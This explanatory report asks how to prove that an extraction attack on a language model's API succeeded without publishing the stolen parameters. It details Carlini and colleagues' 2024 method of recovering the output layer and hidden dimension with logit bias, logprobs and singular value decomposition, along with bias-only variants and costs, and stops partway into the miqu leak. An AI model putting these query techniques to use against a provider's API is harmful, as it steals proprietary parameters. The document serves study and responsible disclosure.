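# Proving that a model-extraction attack succeeded without releasing the stolen parameters

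## What is being claimed, and what a proof would have to show

A model-extraction attack uses a machine-learning model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or facts about its internals. Companies that sell access to large language models keep the parameters secret. Publishing extracted parameters would prove that the attack worked, since other people could load them and compare, but it would also do the harm that the secrecy guards against. Without publication, there is only the attacker's claim, which anyone could make.

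Security researchers face a version of this problem when they find a flaw in widely used software. They can tell the public, which endangers users, or tell only the vendor, who may then do nothing. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "fraught dilemma". Someone with a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme can easily prove it by sending people the code to run, as the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). That doesn't work for model extraction, because everyone who runs a working attack ends up with the parameters. Saying nothing about the method is also unsatisfying, because it gives outsiders nothing to check. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet,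 that they had told the US government, and that they would not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the word of the two companies and a government.

### Parameters, outputs and extraction

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Its parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes these scores. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) gives two reasons to keep parameters secret: training them is enormously expensive, and they are valuable intellectual property.

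Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write such a model as

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p)).

Here p is the prompt, and g is nearly all of the network, which turns the prompt into a vector of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The output matrix W has h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the vector gives l raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the logarithms of those probabilities are the logprobs. In the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so W holds about 131 million numbers, or about 2 percent of the model's 7 billion.

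Customers don't see the model's parameters. They send inputs and receive outputs through an interface called an API, which returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, typically at most 20 according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). An extraction attack works backwards from those outputs to the parameters that produced them.

### Four sizes of claim

"I extracted the model" can mean very different things. At minimum, it means that someone has learned a single fact about the model, such as its hidden dimension. This is useful to a competitor, because width often goes with total size, but it is poor evidence of extraction. The LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues list use only four hidden dimensions between them, so someone familiar with the field has a fair chance of guessing right. Nobody can substantiate the claim openly, either, without revealing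 the whole secret, which is one number.

Recovering one layer is a much larger claim. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrix W of OpenAI models, which is too large to guess. But queries can determine W only up to multiplication by an invertible h × h matrix G. If W · G replaces W and the rest of the network produces G⁻¹ · g(p) instead of g(p), the logits are unchanged. A change to the parameters that leaves the outputs the same is called a symmetry. Since queries reveal only outputs, no number of them can distinguish the two versions.

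A working copy of the whole model would give the same outputs as the original, within some tolerance, on any input. This is a stricter standard than performing equally well. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accuracy, where the stolen model matches the target's performance in some domain, from fidelity, where it matches the target's answers on every input. A competitor who trains a cheaper model on API answers may achieve accuracy, but the resulting parameters are not the provider's. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as services, separates such "functional imitation" from exact extraction, and its example of exact extraction from production models is still the 2024 recovery of a single layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond that layer, and earlier attacks recovered entire networks only when they were small and of a simple type.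 Theory has moved a little further. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites a proof that extraction is efficient for certain models when the attacker sees the probability of every token, but adds that most real APIs do not show all these probabilities.

A bit-exact copy, with the same numbers in the same order, is at the far end. It would be the easiest to check, by comparing two file fingerprints, but it is the hardest to get through an API. Providers often store each parameter in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues observe that this could in principle single out the true W, since only one of the matrices W · G would fall on the permitted values. The search is intractable in general, though perhaps not in every instance. Some symmetries would also remain. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with the weights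 attached to them, keeps every weight at a permitted value and leaves the outputs the same, rounding aside, so queries cannot reveal which order the provider uses. A file that matches the provider's bit for bit is therefore some reason to suspect that it did not come through the API.

### Possession and method

That suspicion points to a confusion, found throughout this subject, between three claims: that the attacker has the parameters, that the attacker got them through the API, and that the method works again. Evidence for one may not support the others.

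A test of possession compares what the prover holds with what the provider runs. An employee who copied the file, or an intruder who took it from a server, passes at least as easily as someone who spent months on queries. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) sets out a way for owners to show that a suspect model derives from theirs. Its thief may have used reverse engineering or an insider, and the verifier can examine the models without knowing which. For a provider, however, it matters a great deal whether the parameters were leaked or extracted, because a leak calls for a search of its own staff and systems, while an extraction calls for changes to the API, which OpenAI and Google both made after the 2024 attack.

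To show that the parameters came through the API, the prover needs evidence of how they were obtained. Work on proving how a model was trained makes a similar distinction. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, treats "the prover possesses a model" as one part of the statement and "the model has been trained on this dataset by this algorithm" as another, which requires a proof of the training itself. For a simple statistical model on 4 gigabytes of data, the prover's measured work took about 70 minutes, while ordinary training took roughly one second. An equivalent proof for extraction, built here by analogy and not taken from the literature, would show that a certain program outputs the parameters when run on a record of genuine API answers. The provider would have to vouch for the record, and at least part of the program would have to be revealed,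 because a secret program might contain leaked parameters and print them whatever answers it received.

Holding stolen parameters does not prove that the extraction method would work again, because the provider may have since blocked the attack. A method can also remain usable after the stolen data is gone. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data from their attack, which did not affect the method. Testing whether the method still works requires a new run against a model whose parameters the prover could not have had beforehand.

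### Commitments

To prove anything about hidden parameters, a prover must first specify which parameters the proof concerns. The prover can do this with a commitment, a short string that fixes the hidden data. The prover can later prove statements about the data, or open the commitment by revealing the data and the randomness used to make the string, but cannot change the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties a commitment needs. It must be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same string to two different sets of data.

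A salted hash is the simplest example. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. The prover draws a random number r of fixed length (the salt), joins it to the data m, and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m).

To open the commitment, the prover publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is binding because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. The salt keeps the committed value hidden. Suppose the prover commits to the hidden dimension 4,096 with no salt. A reader can hash every whole number up to 100,000 in a moment and see which one matches. With a 256-bit salt, the reader would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. Nobody could guess billions of parameters, even without a salt, and Wang accordingly describes a provider that publishes just a hash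 of them. But anyone who obtains a candidate file can test it against an unsalted hash.

A commitment alone establishes very little. A hash of random noise looks just like a hash of GPT-4's parameters, and opening the commitment to show the difference would mean publishing the parameters.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge

What the prover needs is a way to show that the data inside the commitment satisfies some condition without opening it. A zero-knowledge proof of knowledge does this. There is a public statement, a secret that cryptographers call the witness (here, the parameters), and a condition relating the two. Luck and colleagues list three requirements:

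- Completeness: if the witness satisfies the condition and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Knowledge soundness: if the verifier accepts, the prover really has such a witness, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

A proof of extraction has to show that the prover knows the witness. A weaker kind of soundness guarantees only that a suitable witness exists, which would be worthless here because the provider's own parameters already reproduce its outputs. Cryptographers define knowledge using a hypothetical procedure called the extractor, which is unrelated to an extraction attack. It may run the prover's program, rewind it and run it again with different questions. If the extractor could compute the witness from any program that convinces the verifier, then whoever runs that program has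 the witness in every useful sense. Many modern proofs require no interaction, and the prover just publishes one string. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that, for proofs about language models, later users can check this string without matching the prover's computing power.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. A program reads two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the sum. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and produces a proof that the program ran correctly and gave 5. Readers can verify the proof but cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The proof is sound, but it shows nothing of interest because anybody can think of two numbers that add up to 5. An extraction claim needs a condition that is hard to meet without the provider's parameters, and finding one is the main difficulty.

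Google used the same method for a real disclosure. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) announced that a future quantum computer could attack the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer resources than earlier designs required, but Google kept the new designs secret. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives reasons close to the extractor's dilemma: details would help attackers, while an unsubstantiated estimate could itself damage public confidence. The team therefore published a SHA-256 hash of each secret circuit and a proof that a checking program had run the circuit on about 9,000 test inputs, found its answers correct, and confirmed its size.

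The episode exposed two weaknesses within about two months. First, Trail of Bits found bugs in the checking program and used them to forge a proof of an even better circuit. Babbush and colleagues patched the program, and their scientific claims stood, but a verifier evidently has to trust the checking code as well as the cryptography. Second, zero knowledge hides the witness but doesn't stop the announcement from helping rivals. Gidney (2026), a co-author of the Google paper, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that a French researcher matched the hidden circuits two months later with the help of the team's earlier papers. Gidney now favours open publication because a proof draws attention to the problem, assures rivals that a solution exists, and identifies people who could be coerced into revealing it. All three objections also apply to extraction, but a provider can change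 its API before the announcement, which makes a rediscovered method much less useful, whereas nobody can quickly replace Bitcoin's cryptography.

### What every scheme needs

A proof that the extraction succeeded needs a reference that establishes what the provider's true model is. Cuéllar and colleagues did not have this problem when they built proofs of software flaws, because everyone knew which public program the secret exploit attacked. Here the target is also secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) stresses that a proof about committed weights is relative to the commitment, not to any outside reference model. A prover could therefore invent a set of parameters, commit to them, and prove true statements about them. The reference might be the provider's own file, consulted in private, or a commitment that the provider publishes. *Progress on provable inference for large language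 models* (Anthropic, 2026) brings the second option closer, since there the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If the provider will not cooperate, only the API's answers remain, and outsiders then need some assurance that those answers are genuine.

The scheme also needs a test for whether the extracted model matches the original, and the right test depends on how strong the claim is. For a bit-exact copy, checking equality is enough. For a weaker claim, the test needs a tolerance and must allow for symmetries, but a test that is too loose would accept a good imitation.

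Finally, the prover must not be able to fit the evidence to a test they already know. Someone who knows the test prompts in advance can send them to the API, store the answers in a table, and commit to the table. Luck and colleagues showed the general danger with models that passed a 99 percent accuracy test on data their makers had already seen but scored about 30 percent on new data of the same kind. The remedy is a fresh challenge, which is a test input chosen unpredictably after the prover has committed to the recovered parameters.

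Google's team had no outsider to choose the test inputs, so it derived them from the secret circuit, and any change to the circuit changed the tests. This works, but it lets a prover retry in private. A circuit that fails on 1 percent of inputs has practically no chance of passing 9,024 random tests, but one that fails on 0.1 percent passes about once in 8,300 attempts, so a prover could keep making small changes until it passed. Google claimed only that its circuits work on most inputs, so the possibility of retries did not undermine its claim. A prover who claims a near-perfect copy of a model would need far more tests, or test inputs chosen by someone else, with only one attempt allowed.

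## The 2024 extraction that OpenAI confirmed in private

The simplest way to verify extracted parameters is for the provider to check them against its own file. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI whether they had correctly recovered the output matrix of two of its models and the hidden dimension of three more, and the company told them they had. How far anyone else can rely on that confirmation depends partly on what the two sides compared, because the matrix the attack produces looks nothing like the true one.

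### How the attack recovers the last layer

A language model's logits vary much less freely than their number suggests. Take a toy model with four tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of two. For each prompt, the network computes a hidden vector (a, b), and the output matrix W turns it into four logits, say

(a, b, a + b, 2a − b).

A new prompt changes a and b, but the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Once an attacker has seen two answers that are not multiples of each other, every later answer is a combination of those two. In a real model, every logit vector is a combination of the h columns of W. These combinations form the column space of W, which has only h dimensions, even though each vector has l logits, one for each token.

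Suppose the attacker sends n random prompts and sets the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Q = W · H.

The rank of Q, its number of independent columns, cannot exceed h. It equals h when W and H both have rank h, as Carlini and colleagues found for all the larger models they examined. An attacker who sends more than h prompts can therefore find the hidden dimension by computing the rank of Q.

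Rounding complicates the count because computed logits never follow the pattern exactly. The attack therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which rewrites Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of logits. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the answers vary along each direction, and V holds how much of each direction goes into each answer. With perfect arithmetic, exactly h singular values would be nonzero. In practice the others are tiny, so the attacker finds h by looking for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts, then levelled off at about 2,048. Carlini and colleagues also stored the weights of LLaMA 7B in 8 bits and in 4 bits, which made no meaningful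 difference to the measurement.

The same decomposition yields the matrix. Keep only the h large singular values and multiply Q by V. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

U · Σ = Q · V = W · H · V = W · G, where G = H · V.

The attacker can compute U · Σ from the answers alone. This matrix has the same shape and column space as W, but it equals W multiplied by an h × h matrix G that the attacker does not know.

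No production API that the team knew of returned complete logit vectors. OpenAI's returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, through a feature called logit bias that OpenAI still documents. A large bias on four tokens pushes them into the top five beside a fixed reference token, so the attacker can read their logits relative to the reference. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary gives the complete vector, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one vector takes about 25,000 queries. Measuring only the hidden dimension h takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens.

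### Why G stays unknown

An attacker who sees the toy model's logits could equally well suppose that its hidden vector is (c, d), with c = a and d = a + b. The same four logits are then

(c, d − c, d, 3c − d),

which corresponds to a different output matrix. Nothing in the outputs favours one over the other, provided that the rest of the network could produce either hidden vector.

Carlini and colleagues prove that a transformer, the design behind current language models, can do this. In a transformer, the hidden vector is a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. For any invertible h × h matrix S, multiplying the output weights of every layer by S makes the running sum S times what it was, and multiplying the input weights of every layer by S⁻¹ ensures that each layer still reads what it read before. The final hidden vector becomes S · g(p), and the output matrix W · S⁻¹ turns it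 into the same logits as before.

This argument leaves out normalisation, which narrows the choice of S. Almost all language models with a published design rescale the running sum to a fixed length before passing it to a layer, so the two models agree only if S preserves lengths. Such a matrix is called orthogonal and is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. In principle, an attacker could therefore reduce the number of unknowns in W from h² to about h²/2. Carlini and colleagues describe a method for this. Normalised hidden vectors lie on a sphere, which W turns into an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid's shape determines everything about W except the rotation. The method worked on Pythia-14M, a very small model. At a hidden dimension of 2,048, it would need about 2.1 million complete logit vectors, compared with slightly more than 2,048 for the basic attack, and its computing time can grow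 with the sixth power of h. For OpenAI's models, the researchers accepted the larger uncertainty of h² unknowns.

Even so, the answers determine most of W. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G has about 17 million, which leaves about 114 million numbers that together specify the column space. Nobody could guess these, so a match would be very strong evidence of extraction, as long as the comparison ignores only G.

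### Measuring the match on open models

The comparison that Carlini and colleagues used works as follows. Call the recovered matrix R. Find the h × h matrix A that brings R · A as close as possible to the true W, and then compute the root-mean-square of the differences that remain:

alignment error = √( Σ (R · A − W)² / (l · h) ),

where the sum runs over all l · h entries. Finding A is an ordinary least-squares problem for each column of W, with l equations and h unknowns.

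A contains millions of adjustable numbers, but it could not make just any matrix fit, because each column has many more equations than unknowns. Carlini and colleagues do not work this out, but the standard result for least squares gives a remaining error of √(1 − h/l) times the error that a matrix of zeros would leave. For a random matrix of LLaMA 7B's dimensions, that is 93 percent, so almost all of the fit has to come from R itself.

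The team tried the attack on six models with public weights, where they could check the result themselves:

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

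For comparison, they give an error of about 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialised model. They describe this as 100 to 500 times higher than their own errors, which is roughly right for the Pythia and LLaMA models, but it is only 33 to 50 times higher for the two GPT-2 models. That is still a wide margin, and it is the more relevant one for OpenAI's production models, whose errors were about the same size as GPT-2's.

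GPT-2 Small is the only model whose measured dimension clearly differed from its actual width of 768. Carlini and colleagues collected hidden vectors directly from the model for 10,000 queries and found that they varied in only 757 directions. When they ran the model in more precise 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were very weak. The attack had correctly measured how the model behaves, and the model does not quite use its full width.

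This matters for confirmation because a provider that had kept GPT-2 Small secret could truthfully have denied that its hidden dimension was 757. The researchers could explain the discrepancy only because they had the weights. A provider could also create a discrepancy deliberately. Carlini and colleagues propose, as one defence, adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise that is too weak to affect the model's predictions noticeably but strong enough to look real. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

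### What the team recovered from OpenAI

The team attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. The costs are what OpenAI charged, or would have charged, for the queries.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost | Alignment error of W | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
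| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | confirmed but withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | confirmed but withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues are inconsistent about how many matrices they recovered. Their text says the attack on the entire layer worked for all five models, but their results table marks it as not implemented for three of them, "to preserve security of the weights". The table is more specific, and it reports alignment errors only for ada and babbage. OpenAI's confirmation of a recovered matrix therefore covers only these two older models, both narrower than LLaMA 7B. For the models behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI confirmed only the hidden dimension.

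An alignment error of 5 × 10⁻⁴ means little without the typical size of the entries of W, because if every entry were half as large, the error of an equally good recovery would be half as large too. OpenAI knows that size for ada and babbage. Outsiders don't, so they can only compare the errors with those for GPT-2. According to Carlini and colleagues, GPT-3, the family that includes ada and babbage, inherited almost its entire architecture from GPT-2. The GPT-2 errors were 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the production figures are about what a successful attack should give. Dividing each error by the root-mean-square size of the true entries would have made it meaningful by itself, but would also have revealed one more number about the model.

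### How the confirmation worked

Nicholas Carlini, the first author, who was then at Google DeepMind, told the podcast Latent Space that Google's lawyers refused to let him attack OpenAI's models unless OpenAI agreed. People he knew at OpenAI said yes, on condition that he delete the results afterwards, and he asked for their general counsel to put that in writing. The team obtained advance permission for only five production models, the ones in the table.

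Carlini and colleagues had found the idea behind the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of production models. They built a proof of concept in November, and in December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable.

In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), a podcast interview, Carlini recalled sending OpenAI the recovered weights: "I said is this right and they said yes". Sending R to OpenAI was safer than sending W to the researchers. Computing the alignment error requires both matrices, and OpenAI already had W, so it learned nothing new about its own model from R. Sending W would have given the researchers the one thing their attack could not recover. Carlini and colleagues do not say who ran the calculation. For a matrix as large as LLaMA 7B's, it takes only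 on the order of a trillion multiplications, or a few seconds on a graphics processor. To check the hidden dimensions, the two sides only had to compare one number with another.

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the hidden dimensions of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they agreed. They published those of the other three models, ada, babbage and babbage-002, on the grounds that these had since been deprecated. This was true of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had said would no longer be available from 4 January 2024. But babbage-002 was OpenAI's replacement for both, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an online list of retirements, gives its shutdown date as 28 September 2026.

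The researchers then deleted all the data from the attack. They later devised a test that uses logits to tell which of two common kinds of normalisation a model has. They could apply it to ada and babbage, whose logprobs they still had at the time, but they had already deleted those of the GPT-3.5 models. Because of the deletion, they also can no longer produce the matrices if someone questions the comparison.

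A cryptographic commitment could have preserved some evidence without the researchers keeping the data. They could have published a salted hash of R before sending R to OpenAI, and OpenAI could have kept the file and the salt. Years later, an auditor could have checked the file against the hash and compared it with the archived W. Nobody did this, and the idea is this report's own. It would have required the researchers to trust OpenAI not to lose the file.

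Google changed its API first, after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI kept both logit bias and logprobs but stopped the bias from affecting the returned logprobs. This made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues also worked out how to recover logits from the bias alone, by adjusting it until the model's preferred token changes. Their best version needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query for the original attack. They released the paper later in March.

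### What an outside reader has to take on trust

The comparison took place in private, so readers have to trust that OpenAI checked the recovered matrices against the parameters of the models it was actually serving, and that the two published errors came from that check. Readers have even less evidence for gpt-3.5-turbo, because the number OpenAI confirmed has been withheld. They also cannot check whether the promise to delete the data was kept.

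A match by itself could not show that the parameters came from the attack rather than from someone inside OpenAI. One of the fourteen authors, Eric Wallace, is listed as working there, though nothing suggests that he supplied any parameters. OpenAI was in a much better position than the public to settle this because it runs the API. Recovering babbage's matrix took up to 40 million queries, which should have left a conspicuous trail in its logs. Whether anyone checked them is not on record.

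The best support comes from the tests on open models. Anyone can download Pythia or LLaMA, run the published method and compute the alignment error without relying on OpenAI. If the method recovers the last layer of those models from their logits, it should do the same for ada, and a leak isn't needed to explain the result. The remaining question is whether the API gave away accurate logits, and other researchers had similar findings. Carlini and colleagues mention that Chiu published a similar way of reconstructing logits during the disclosure period. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

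OpenAI's change to the API is also evidence. It made the product less useful, and some customers complained. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that since 3 March the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer affected the returned logprobs. Posters in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March. A company is unlikely to break a feature over an attack it believes is imaginary. But the change shows only that OpenAI took the leak of logits seriously, because it would have had the same reason to act if the recovered matrix had been noticeably less accurate than the paper reports.

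Wallace's name on the paper makes a false report of OpenAI's answer much less likely, because his colleagues would have noticed it. So does naming each model, which gave OpenAI five specific claims it could have contradicted in public. But Wallace shares the credit for a successful attack, so he is not an independent examiner. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. Reviewers could assess the mathematics and the experiments on open models, but they had no more access to OpenAI's weights than any other reader.

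This evidence leaves little room for reasonable doubt about the 2024 result. Inventing it would have required fourteen people at five institutions to sign a false claim about a company that employed one of them, and that company to keep quiet. This is good evidence of the ordinary kind, but it depends on who these people are, so an anonymous attacker with the same matrix could not have used it.

### Why a provider might say yes or no

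OpenAI's confirmation is more credible because it went against some of the company's interests. OpenAI had to admit that its API had leaked parameters. It is also reluctant to disclose details about its models, and its GPT-4 technical report left out even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

However, the admission did OpenAI very little harm. The company was about to retire two of the models, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. By cooperating, OpenAI also learned of the flaw months before the public, had time to fix it, obtained a promise of deletion, and kept the two most sensitive numbers out of the paper. A company that refused to cooperate might have got none of this.

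These incentives would be very different if someone had extracted a whole current model. By confirming the claim, the provider would tell competitors, investors and potential buyers of the stolen file that it was genuine. The provider would be tempted to deny the claim, and the denial would be hard to refute. Without an independent reference, outsiders would have only the two parties' conflicting statements about whether the matrices match. The attacker could settle the dispute only by publishing the parameters, which an attacker who had promised to delete them could not do.

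A provider could also give a false confirmation, though the motive is less obvious. One that pads its output matrix to make it look wider, as in the defence described above, would have good reason to tell an attacker that the inflated width was correct. OpenAI had little to gain from doing this with ada and babbage.

An honest provider also has reason to stay silent because its answers leak information. Suppose its models came in only four hidden dimensions, like LLaMA's. If it truthfully confirmed or denied each guess, anyone could find a model's hidden dimension in at most four guesses, without any attack. Matrices do not have this problem, but a provider that answers some questions and declines others may reveal something by declining. The safest general policy is to answer only people with whom it has an agreement, so that outsiders can't infer from its silence whether a claim is true.

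### Who can use this route

In practice, only people who had asked first could get private confirmation. Even in the 2024 work, its reach was limited. Carlini and colleagues name Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but report no measurements for it, although most of them worked at Google DeepMind. Carlini also told Latent Space that one or two other providers, which the paper does not name, were vulnerable. The team sent advance copies of the paper to everyone who might be affected, including companies on whose models it had been unable to verify the attack precisely, so readers have a warning about those models but no result.

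The same attack has become harder to run since then, and not only because of the changes of March 2024. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. A researcher who wants a provider to confirm an extraction may now need the provider's help to run the test.

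Someone who extracts parameters without permission is in a much worse position. To ask the provider for confirmation, they must admit to an attack that probably breached the terms of service and give the evidence to the party most likely to sue. The provider does not have to reply. If it does, it can demand silence or deletion in return, and the attacker will have no way to show anyone else what it said.

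## Two 2024 cases that outsiders could check

An attacker doesn't need the provider's answer if outsiders can check the claim themselves, as they could in two cases from early 2024. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the hidden dimension of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, along with a method that any customer could in principle repeat. A few weeks earlier, somebody had posted the parameters of an unreleased model online, and users traced them to the French company Mistral.

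### A hidden dimension for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues measured the hidden dimension much as Carlini's team did, by counting the independent directions in which the model's answers vary. Between 1 and 19 February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of next-token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, one dated version of the model. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The team treated this as an upper limit on the hidden dimension, because faulty outputs would add directions that the model does not have. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, since hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two. With 504 faulty outputs, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

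The team had some reason to expect bad data, because OpenAI's API gave slightly different answers to the same query. Perhaps several copies of the model were running on different hardware, and a logit vector built from different copies' answers would not fit the pattern. To tell the copies apart, the team left the two most likely tokens without a bias. The gap between their logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, so it identifies the copy that answered. This uses two of the five logprobs in each answer. Assuming four copies, a complete vector then takes about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000.

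The guess of 4,096 is less well supported than the measurement. It requires about one output in twelve to have been faulty, whereas in tests on open Pythia models the drop came exactly at the true hidden dimension. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a forum post about the paper, gives about even odds to a different number, 4,608, which lies inside the measured range and so requires no faulty outputs. As 9 × 512, it would also suit Nvidia's A100 chips, which divide a matrix multiplication among 108 processors, a number divisible by nine. That 4,096 is a power of two is not a strong argument for it either, since two of the four hidden dimensions in the LLaMA family, 5,120 and 6,656, are not powers of two, and neither is the 1,536 of OpenAI's babbage-002. On the public evidence, 4,608 looks like the better guess.

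OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either number. It privately confirmed the hidden dimensions of two other versions of the model to Carlini and colleagues, and asked them to withhold the figures. If all three versions have the same hidden dimension, Carlini's team knows whether the estimate is right but has agreed not to say. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo as an estimated upper limit and, in the same table, marks babbage-002's 1,536 as confirmed.

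### How fixing the flaw removed the check

The estimate was credible because other people could repeat the measurement. Finlayson and colleagues put the cost of learning such facts about gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000. A sceptic with an account could have checked the estimate through OpenAI's ordinary service, without having to trust the researchers. Repeatability also discourages lying, even if nobody repeats the work, because anyone who invents a number risks exposure if someone tries.

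Repeating the measurement has limits as evidence, because if OpenAI had padded its output matrix to make the model look wider, everyone would have got the same wrong answer. Anyone who repeats a working attack also learns the secret, which hardly matters for a number already published but would matter for a whole output matrix.

OpenAI changed its API on 3 March 2024, thirteen days after the team finished collecting data. The paper must have come out after the change, because it cites a web page accessed on 12 March. By the time the public could read the estimate, nobody could repeat the measurement using the team's method.

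Outsiders could still use the slower method, which adjusts the bias alone. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the whole column space this way would cost $16,384, compared with $512 using biased logprobs. The $16,384 estimate looks too low because it allows eight calls per token, while a binary search to the precision they assume takes about 27. At that rate, the cost would be roughly $54,000. Carlini's more efficient method, at 3.7 calls per token, would cost about $7,600 at the same prices. Measuring only the hidden dimension is cheaper, so a determined sceptic could still have paid for a check.

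That option is no longer available either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and 28 September for the two versions that Carlini's team measured. OpenAI adds that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity. Repeating the measurement therefore requires the company's agreement, which a public check was supposed to make unnecessary.

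This timing resulted from the way security researchers normally disclose flaws, which is to give the vendor time to fix them before publishing. With ordinary software, anyone who has kept the old version can still demonstrate the flaw on it, but customers of a hosted model have no old version to keep. If the provider fixes the leak before publication, as OpenAI did here, the public hears of the claim only after the easy check is no longer possible.

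In a university lecture, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) gave students possible rules to debate, two of which bear on this problem. One would require APIs to show token probabilities so that outsiders can audit models. Depending on how much an API had to show, this could keep the check available but also let the leak continue, since both use the same API responses. The other would require a public hash for every version of a model. This would not help anyone repeat an old measurement, but it would establish which model was measured, even if the provider later changed the model behind the name.

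### The miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, an anonymous 4chan user linked to the files on that message board the same day. People soon suspected that the model was Mistral's. Its Hugging Face page gave the same prompt format (the markers that go around a user's message) as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". A quantised model stores its parameters at reduced precision so it can run on smaller machines.

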